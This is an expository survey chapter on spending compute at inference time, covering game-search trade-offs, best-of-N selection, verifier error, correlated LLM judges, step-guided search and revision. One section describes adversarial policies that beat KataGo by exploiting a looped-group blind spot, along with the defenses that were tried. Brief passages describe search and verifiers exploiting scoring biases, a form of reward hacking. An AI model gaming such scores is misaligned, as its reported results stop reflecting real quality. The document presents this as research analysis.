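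Training happens once, but a program searches at every move. Let T be the compute used for the original training. Ten times the training adds 9T and reduces all later search compute by 14/15, so it lowers the total if search would otherwise use more than about 9.6T. A program that will play only a few games should therefore search more, and one that will play millions should train more. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and later reasoned that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

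For any one network, strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, so extra search eventually added little. In the range between random and perfect play, a player with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that the same odds arise in a lottery where one player draws N random numbers, the other draws 2N, and the highest number wins. Each of the 3N numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player wins two thirds of the time.

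This lottery is best-of-N with a perfect verifier. It predicts that a player with ten times its opponent's compute wins 10 games out of 11, a difference of 400 Elo. That is close to the figure of about 500 that Jones measured for training compute, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence. The boards were also small enough for perfect play to be known, so the exchange rate may not carry over to Go.

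### A blind spot that survives heavy search

Self-play corrects the network's errors only in the kinds of positions that self-play produces. Even within that range, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders long after more advanced ideas, although human beginners learn them early. A ladder is a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for errors outside that range in KataGo. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

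The adversary is bad at Go. It ranked around 17 kyu on a public server and lost to a novice on the research team. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a closed loop of stones, then surrounding and capturing the loop. A human player could easily save the stones, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

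| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, while the adversary used 600. More search clearly helped KataGo, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

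With more search, KataGo also found some of the moves it had missed. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 simulations, had made the losing mistake against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 simulations, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the final adversary had trained against a KataGo that searched more, and its traps required looking further ahead. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 against the earlier version.

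KataGo was then tested on five games it had lost with a million simulations per move. Given a billion simulations at the last position in each game where it could still have won, it chose a losing move in all five. The test used only games KataGo had already lost, so it doesn't give a general failure rate, but it does show that a thousandfold increase in simulations can fail to correct an error.

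A likely reason is that the search depends on the same network that makes the error. With just 100 legal moves per turn, there are 10^16 possible sequences of eight moves, ten million times as many as a billion simulations could try. The search therefore uses the network to select which sequences to examine and to evaluate the positions they lead to. If the network rates the looped group as safe, its evaluations will do little to guide the search to the moves that save the group until some simulations happen to reach the capture.

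Elo ratings can completely hide such an error because they are based on the assumption, as Jones notes, that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one. Here the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. A scaling curve measured against ordinary opponents would show KataGo improving steadily without revealing the problem.

### Can training remove the blind spot?

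In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with looped groups. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network with 4,096 simulations per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The team then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The last column gives the adversary's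 training compute as a percentage of the defended program's.

| Defended program | Adversary's wins at 65,536 simulations | Adversary's training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

All four of these adversaries still won by capturing looped groups, with variations that look minor to a person. Training the May 2024 version of KataGo on positions from the adversary that beat the December version cut that adversary's win rate at 4,096 simulations from 65% to 3%. But a new adversary that built larger loops won 75% of its games. Convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause, because the transformer failed too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only meets an opponent that plays as it does. The transformer had relatively little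 training, so a larger one might do better.

Search defended well against some of the other attacks. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096. Extra search helped the defended programs less against the strongest adversaries than it would have against an equal opponent.

People can use the weakness too. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team beat a leading bot even after giving it a head start of nine stones. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the champion Ke Jie, who had lost to AlphaGo, said in an August 2026 livestream that odd, deliberately weak-looking play can beat today's top programs even after giving them the same head start. His remark was not a test, so it doesn't establish which programs are still vulnerable.

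In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the program to withstand them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could find attacks much faster and train it on a large enough variety of them.

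## How far does better or more checking raise the limit?

KataGo still made the mistake after a billion simulations, probably because every simulation relied on the same wrong evaluation. With language models, the user can often change how candidates are checked, by running the same verifier several times on each one, combining different verifiers, or using a stronger verifier. Repeated runs only average out a verifier's random errors. Combining verifiers can also reduce bias, as long as they don't share it.

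*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how grader errors affect accuracy, using 512 GSM8K questions with 32 candidate answers each. With a perfect grader, the system got 77.2% of the questions right, which equals coverage. Reversing a random 10% of the grader's verdicts cut accuracy to 53.1%. Reversing 30% cut it to 28.7%, well below the 45.5% from a majority vote.

If each call to a grader were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three calls would be wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote of nine only 0.09%. If the grader was wrong about the same candidates on every call, repeating the check would change nothing. Real graders fall somewhere between these cases.

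### Checking each candidate fifty times

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both to generate answers and to check them. The model wrote 200 candidates per question. In each check, it rewrote the candidate as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and gave a yes-or-no verdict. A candidate's score was the average of up to 50 verdicts. If the top three scores were within 5% of each other and the answers differed, the model compared the leading candidates in pairs, 100 times per pair. The candidate that won the most pairings became the final answer.

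The table gives the number of questions answered correctly. LiveBench is a collection of recent test questions.

| Selection from 200 candidates | AIME 2024 (15 questions) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (one attempt) | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Repeated checks | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Repeated checks and comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
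| Perfect (coverage) | 11 | 495 | 164 | 137 |

The full method recovers 46–70% of the gap between one attempt and coverage, while voting recovers 16–49%. Each score comes from a single run, and the AIME set is tiny. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 candidates was correct and 124 shared the same wrong answer, so voting would choose that wrong answer. Checking gave the correct candidate the highest score, 98%, compared with 76% for the highest-scoring wrong answer and 36% for the most common one.

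Comparisons helped most on MATH, where the three leading candidates scored nearly 90% on average, so the scores barely separated them. Language models often miss a mistake when they read a solution on its own, but they recognize mistakes better when told where to look. If two solutions reach different answers, at least one contains an error, and the point where they diverge is a good place to look for it.

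Zhao and colleagues also found that selection became more accurate as the pool grew, even though more candidates should have made the choice harder. They measured this only on questions with at least one correct candidate and kept the number of checks per candidate fixed. They attribute the improvement to larger pools being more likely to include a correct solution that is also rigorous and clearly written, which the verifier can recognize more easily. In best-of-N terms, the highest score among correct candidates rose faster than the highest score among wrong ones.

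This checking is expensive. At the prices of the time, one AIME question with 200 candidates, each checked 50 times, cost about $650. Discarding weak candidates after ten checks would cut that to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier would cut it to $12. But when Flash checked Pro's candidates, the scores were 7, 456, 119 and 84. On the two larger mathematics sets, the only gain over a majority vote was one extra question on LiveBench Math.

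### When repeated judging backfires

Iyengar derives the exact condition under which extra checks lower the precision ceiling. Suppose a system accepts a candidate if most of k calls to a verifier accept it, where k is odd. Let T_k be the share of correct candidates that pass this majority test and F_k the share of wrong ones. On a problem with solve rate p, the odds that an accepted candidate is correct are then

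p/(1 − p) × T_k/F_k.

Using k calls instead of one lowers these odds, and therefore the ceiling, exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

The majority test must raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This can happen because taking a majority makes the more common verdict even more likely. A majority of nine calls will accept a wrong answer 95% of the time if each call accepts it 75% of the time.

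In both examples below, p is 0.4. Each verifier call has a 75% chance of accepting a wrong answer for 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance for the rest. In the first example, the verifier always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. In the second, each call has a 60% chance of accepting any correct answer.

| Calls per candidate | Ceiling, first example | Ceiling, second example |
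| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| 9 | 51.3% | 46.1% |
| Unlimited | 50.0% | 52.6% |

In both examples, the majority vote accepts more wrong answers than a single call does. In the second, it also accepts correct answers that a single call would often reject, and with enough calls this outweighs the harm from the extra wrong answers.

Iyengar tested the condition on candidates from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, sending each call to one of eight language-model judges at random. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. The condition therefore holds for the pooled data, but the harm was small. With up to 64 candidates, the success rate changed by between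 −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra calls were mostly a waste of money.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Repeated calls therefore helped the same eight judges on this benchmark but not on the other. A user can find out whether repeated calls help by having the judges check a few dozen labeled candidates several times each.

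### Why ten judges count as three or four

Different judges help less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of samples, the panel was worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

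The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation that kept each judge's error rates but made the errors independent, the panel was right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Many of these items are ambiguous even to people, so some answers counted as shared errors may be reasonable readings.

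More accurate judges can be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each item hardly changed the correlations between the frontier models. Mistakes in the benchmark's labels could explain part of this correlation, since they would account for a larger share of an accurate judge's apparent errors.

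A larger effective size doesn't guarantee better decisions. Adding the five small models, with one prompt each, to a panel of six frontier models doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 judges, but raised its accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies got 93.3% on their own. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3%.

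### Giving better verifiers more weight

A plain vote gives accurate and inaccurate verifiers equal weight. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, which weights each verifier by its estimated accuracy and needs very few labeled answers to do so.

Let π be the share of candidates that are correct, and let T and F be a verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong candidates. If verifiers i and j err independently, the probability that both accept a candidate is

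π × T_i × T_j + (1 − π) × F_i × F_j.

Weaver can measure this probability without knowing any correct answers. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate, which equals πT + (1 − π)F, gives another equation. With 33 verifiers there are 528 pairs, so there are 561 equations for 66 unknown rates. Weaver searches for the rates that fit best, and estimates π from labels for about 1% of the questions. It then uses the rates to update the odds that each candidate is correct. An acceptance by a verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 triples those odds, while one by a verifier with T = 0.6 and F = 0.5 raises them by only a fifth.

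Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using 33 reward models and judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

| Selection | Average of four benchmarks | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (one attempt) | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Ten leading reward models, equal weights | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
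| Perfect (coverage) | 91.9% | 81.0% |

These gains are very large, and they seem to conflict with Kohli's finding that weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and independent judges. One likely reason for the difference is that Kohli's judges were about equally good, with error rates of 28–36%, so weighting some more than others could help only a little. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' verifiers differed in success rate by up to 37.5 points.

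Weaver still assumes that verifiers make independent errors, so it counts the same evidence more than once when they share errors. Adding more verifiers brought smaller gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions. Iyengar used their published scores to pick answers and got 86–93% on MATH-500, but only about 43% on a larger set of GPQA questions, where a single call to a judge got 46–49%. Weaver's weights may therefore need testing on each new set of questions.

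Running 33 verifiers on every candidate also takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained one model with 400 million parameters to reproduce the verifiers' combined score. It kept about 98% of their accuracy and cut the compute for checking by up to 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, so the result doesn't show how well it works on a new kind of task.

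### Training a stronger verifier

A discriminative verifier outputs a score directly, while a generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes more compute per check but lets it work through a solution step by step. In *When To Solve, When To Verify* by Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), a small model trained on GPT-4o's written checks matched the accuracy of the same model given only a prompt, with up to 16 times less compute.

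Many developers now train verifiers with reinforcement learning, which rewards the verifier for correct verdicts. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to judge written proofs. On recent competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 22.9% to 54.0%, and the verifier still accepted 95% of the correct proofs.

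The same training hardly helped on problems with a numerical answer. Among accepted solutions, the share with the right answer rose from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise. Meanwhile, the verifier went from accepting 67% of correct solutions to accepting 17%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it mainly learned to detect poor style, such as missing justifications, and became stricter.

Tests of verifiers can easily mislead. On one existing set of graded proofs, a rule that checked only for the word "triangle" and a line of three dashes was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. Models in that set often failed at geometry, and the models that wrote the best proofs often separated sections with dashes. A verifier that learns such shortcuts will fail when the generator changes its formatting.

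Verifiers also report mistakes that aren't there. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system with a second check that examines the verifier's objections to a proof. The system also uses extra compute to check difficult proofs, and the resulting verdicts serve as training labels without human grading.

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. Learning from their own fresh attempts mattered most for the small verifiers, and written reasoning mattered most for the largest. Voting over repeated calls to a verifier gave modest gains, too small to make up for leaving out any of the main parts of the training.

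Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a model to reconstruct a solution's reasoning from its answer. A candidate gets a high score if its reasoning looks likely given its answer. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, this raised selection accuracy from 75.3% with majority voting to 96.9%. However, the generator had only 0.6 billion parameters, and a few lines of code can check Countdown answers exactly, so the method is still unproven on problems without an exact check, where people would need it.

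### Dividing the budget between candidates and checks

Comparing verifiers at the same number of candidates hides the cost of checking. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, S candidates with V checks each cost

S × (1 + λV).

Singhi and colleagues allowed their trained verifier twice as many tokens as a solution, so generating a solution and checking it 32 times takes 65 times as much compute as generating it alone. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, checking needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, checking needed four times as much compute to match voting on AIME 2025. Checking helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled Llama's best voting score, using 256 times as much compute.

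They then measured the best split for each budget C on MATH. The best number of candidates grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of checks per candidate in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many candidates and 2.5 times as many checks of each. These exponents come from one kind of verifier on one benchmark, but the finding that candidates should grow faster than checks also held for other models.

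Iyengar argues that no fixed rule works everywhere. Instead of using one, the planner SPLIT, released in October 2026, starts with a small labeled trial, typically 32 attempts at each of a set of sample problems. It uses the results to estimate how solve rates vary, how often the verifier errs, and how strongly errors correlate between models and between repeated checks. It then predicts the success rate for every combination of generators, candidates and checks within the budget, and chooses the best.

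On problems outside the trial, SPLIT lost 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points compared with the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The table shows the average loss when the eight judges checked the candidates.

| Rule | Points lost on MATH-500 | Points lost on GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Candidates grow faster than checks (Singhi and colleagues' exponents) | 0.05 | 1.20 |
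| Always one check | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Always using the strongest generator lost about 12 points on MATH, as did Iyengar's version of Singhi and colleagues' rule. At small budgets, neither rule could fit in even one attempt by the large model, so neither produced an answer. The second result applies to Iyengar's adaptation of the exponents, which Singhi and colleagues fitted for a single generator.

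SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. On MATH, its worst forecast at each budget was off by 11.1 points on average, but most of that error affected all options alike, and its choices lost only 0.54 points. It still needs a suitable model of the verifier. For software issues, a version that assumed the same error rates on every issue lost 2.36 points, while one that let the rates vary lost 0.33.

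### What an exact checker changes

A proof checker such as Lean removes most of these trade-offs. If it never accepts a wrong candidate, the precision ceiling is 100%, and the success formula reduces to

success = 1 − (1 − TPR × p)^N.

Checking a proof a second time adds nothing, wrong candidates waste only compute, and drawing more candidates can't make the result worse. The generator can also be unreliable or write in a strange style, because the checker's verdict doesn't depend on how convincing a proof looks.

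Even with an exact checker, a model can get a wrong answer if it translates the problem badly into a formal statement. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) measures how much this matters, using an exact checker on logic puzzles that a model first restates as formulas. The results below are for eight candidates per puzzle.

| People in the puzzle | Formulas the checker could read | Formulas that matched the puzzle | Gain over a vote |
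| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 96% | 70% | 37 points |
| 5 | 92% | 45% | 16 points |

Most of the formulas were readable in both cases, but far fewer had the correct meaning when the puzzle had five people. Larger puzzles are also harder to solve, so the poorer translations may not explain the whole drop. Translation errors are easier to manage when a person writes or reviews the statement, because they only have to do it once per problem, whereas reviewing the candidates would mean reading every one.

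Many tasks have no formal statement. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean can't process every mathematical proof, and nobody has a formal definition of a good essay or a sensible business plan.

An exact checker also can't supply an answer that the generator never produces. Of the 44 olympiad questions in Zhao and colleagues' LiveBench Math set, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 20 correctly at least once in 200 attempts per question. Their method got 10 right. Perfect checking would have raised that to 20 and left the other 24 unsolved.

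## Do longer reasoning and step-by-step search do better than independent samples?

Independent samples can't build on one another. If an attempt goes wrong at its ninth step, the next attempt has to get the first eight steps right again. A longer chain of reasoning, a revised answer or a branch of a search tree can keep the part that worked, so it may reach answers that the model would almost never produce in one fresh attempt.

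Step-by-step search can require far fewer generated steps than independent sampling. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the generator gets each step right half the time, and a single wrong step spoils the solution. A complete attempt is then correct with probability (1/2)^10, or about once in 1,000 attempts, so each success takes about 10,000 generated steps. If a perfect checker tests each step before the generator moves on, each step takes two tries on average, so the whole solution takes an average of 20 generated steps.

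Now suppose the checker accepts every correct step but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. Since half the proposed steps are correct, an accepted step is correct with probability 1/(1 + f), and all n steps are correct with probability 1/(1 + f)^n.

| Wrong steps accepted | Tries needed for ten steps | Success, ten steps | Success, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 19.8 | 91% | 37% |
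| 5% | 19.0 | 61% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 16.7 | 16% | under 0.001% |

A step checker with 5% false positives is still very useful on the ten-step problem. A verifier with the same false-positive rate that checks only complete solutions would have a precision ceiling of 1.9%, compared with 61% for the step checker. But the errors compound with length, and on a 100-step problem the same step checker almost always lets a wrong step through. With an exact check of the final answer, the system could recover from much of this by starting again after a failure. The ten-step problem would then take about 31 tries on average.

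### Search guided by step scores

In practice, step checkers are usually step reward models, also called process reward models, which score each step of an unfinished solution. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one without human labels by having the generator finish the solution several times from each step and recording how often the answer was right. Go programs used playouts in much the same way.

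They then used the scores for beam search on 500 MATH problems, with Google's PaLM 2-S* as the generator. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, for example, the search keeps the best four of 16 partial solutions at each step, and the generator continues each in four ways.

With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N when both used the same reward model. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew toward 256 solutions, and it often ended up doing worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search, which generates a few steps ahead before scoring each step, generally did worse than the other methods at equal compute.

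The results depended heavily on problem difficulty, which Snell and colleagues divided into five levels by the generator's own solve rate. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. It consistently beat best-of-N on the next two, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. Some of the solutions beam search found ended in repetitive, nearly empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. This is reward hacking again. A search selects by score at every step, so it has many more chances than best-of-N to exploit the verifier's biases.

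Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly beat best-of-N with a quarter of the compute, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. That figure excludes the compute needed to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

Later comparisons were less favorable to search. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared the coverage of beam search and repeated sampling with two 7-billion-parameter generators. On GSM8K, search guided by a step reward model led by over 20 points when each method produced one complete solution. It was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. Search had an advantage in these comparisons because it generated eight continuations for every path it kept.

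The main cause was pruning. In 77–89% of the failed searches they examined, the search had discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. Repeated sampling never discards an attempt, so its coverage keeps rising. Pruning did the most harm on hard problems, where Snell and colleagues had found search most useful. But the two studies measured different things. Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the submitted answer, and losing coverage matters less for accuracy if the verifier would have failed to select the correct candidates anyway.

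*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared best-of-8 sampling with tree search on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Final-answer accuracy averaged 72.7% for best-of-8, 71.9% for beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. Coverage with eight attempts was 79.8%, so the generator sometimes found correct answers that the reward model failed to rank first. The reward model's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. The most important choices in a search come early, when the scores are least reliable. The study tested only one generator and one reward model.

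How wide a search should be depends on the quality of the scores. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), one correct candidate competes with n − 1 wrong ones. Its true quality is higher by Δ, and every score has random noise with standard deviation σ. The luckiest wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from noise, which equals Δ when

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

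This gives about eight candidates if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. Dalal and colleagues kept k paths and generated k continuations of each, so a width of k means k² candidates. On 5,975 questions in ten subjects, they compared scores from a step reward model with the likelihood that the generator itself gave to the text.

| Generator | Accuracy without search | Change at width 4, likelihood | Change at width 4, step reward model |
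| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | about 0 | +3.4 points |

Better scores mattered more than wider search. The formula is pessimistic, though, because it assumes exactly one correct candidate however large the pool gets. If correct candidates make up a constant share of the pool, equal random noise slows the gains but doesn't reverse them. The losses when scoring by likelihood therefore probably involve bias too, such as higher scores for fluent but wrong steps. These losses are also uncertain, with a standard error of 3.4 points for Llama at width 4. The experiments stopped at width 4, so they don't show where the reward model's limit lies.

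*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) also found that choosing beams by likelihood gave flat or falling accuracy, this time on AIME and difficult science questions. Search can still help with a suitable step reward model. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500 when the method was chosen separately for each generator, reward model and difficulty level.

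### Revising an answer or starting again

Sequential methods use the budget to extend one line of work instead of starting many separate ones. Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to think at length before answering, already check and correct themselves within a single response. Users can also make them think longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method that blocks the marker that ends a model's thinking and adds "Wait" instead. Accuracy rose with longer thinking, and the trend continued to some extent when the method prevented the model from stopping two, four or six times.

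Another approach is to show the model its finished answer and ask for a better one. This can repair a wrong answer or spoil a correct one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy as

(1 − p)r − pd,

where p is the accuracy before revision, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d is the share of correct answers that it loses. Revision helps only if p is below r/(r + d). If both rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy also approaches r/(r + d) however many rounds follow, so a chain of revisions has a ceiling of its own.

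Snell and colleagues measured a d of about 38% for a model they had trained to revise. Its training examples included only wrong earlier answers, so it had never learned to leave a correct one alone. If it also corrected 20% of wrong answers, its ceiling would be only 34%. When they kept every version and chose among them by vote or reward model, a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. A single chain worked best for easy questions and several shorter chains for hard ones, probably because hard questions are more likely to need an entirely different approach.

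Two studies from April 2026 reached opposite conclusions about newer models. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a 36-billion-parameter model on 456 hard programming-contest problems. In each round, the model writes a program and then judges it eight times. If all eight verdicts are positive, the chain of rounds ends. Otherwise, the model revises the program to address one of the objections. The system submits the program with the most positive verdicts. The table gives approximate figures, with compute measured in tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes.

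| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Independent attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| One chain of revisions | 160,000 | 49% |
| One chain of revisions | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 chains | 7.6 million | 61% |

The single chain did better than independent attempts at every budget tested, but it leveled off at 55%. Running 16 chains raised the score to 61% and used about 15 times as many tokens. Sixteen independent attempts by a closely related model also had 61% coverage, so with a perfect verifier they would have reached the same score with about a million tokens. Much of the extra compute therefore made up for imperfect checking.

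In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found that independent attempts did better than sequential ones. They tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems, using chains of up to eight solutions. They then tested three possible explanations for the gap.

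Independent attempts benefit from selection by vote or by tests, but that explained only part of the gap between them and chains. Applying the same selection to the versions in a chain didn't close the gap. Longer input didn't explain the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was about 63% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code added before each programming problem, compared with 62% without it.

The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. When earlier solutions were in the prompt, the models generated much less reasoning and often repeated those solutions. In one chain on an AIME problem whose answer is 735, the seventh and eighth solutions used nearly the same flawed argument and both gave 147. Even error messages from failed tests didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same failing program three times in one chain.

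Training probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to judge and revise programs, and each revision responded to a specific objection. Gu and colleagues used models without such training and mostly gave them a general request to answer again or look for problems. They also gave both methods the same number of solutions rather than tokens, although later solutions in a chain took less thinking. When *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared the two approaches at equal compute, sequential refinement did better for GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, without extra training.

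Yang and colleagues' results from October 2026 suggest that simple self-review adds little for current models. They limited each method to a multiple of the budget for one answer and counted every call toward that limit, including calls for selection and critique. The table shows results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a limit of four times the single-answer budget.

| Tasks | One attempt | Several attempts or plans, model picks one | Critique and revision |
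| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (60) | 77% | 87% | 80% |
| Programming (100) | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| Multi-step work in apps (160) | 49% | 51% | 34% |

In mathematics, revision corrected one wrong answer and filled in one that was missing. Although both methods had the same limit, revision cost only about half as much as the three attempts with selection. In the app tasks, a review after every two turns lowered the number of successes from 78 to 55. An agent's actions there change the environment, so the system can't simply go back to an earlier version after bad advice. The model's best mathematics result cost $0.176 per problem, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 got 95% right with a single attempt at $0.103 per problem.

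### Can a model think for too long?

Agarwal and colleagues generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight models and compared the accuracy of short and long attempts. They counted an attempt as long if it exceeded the model's median length, and used only problems that had both short and long attempts.

| Model | Easy problems, short | Easy, long | Hard problems, short | Hard, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
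| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

Long attempts did worse on easy problems for every model. On hard problems, they did better for some models and worse for others, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to differences in training. The table shows only a correlation, and a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case cutting the attempt short wouldn't make it correct. A user can still use the pattern to select an answer by drawing several attempts and taking a vote among the shortest ones.

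Experiments by Gema and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, provide stronger evidence that length itself can do harm. On artificial tasks such as counting with distracting details, longer reasoning could reinforce mistakes and lower accuracy. The best length therefore depends on both the model and the problem, and forcing longer reasoning on every problem can make answers to easy ones worse.

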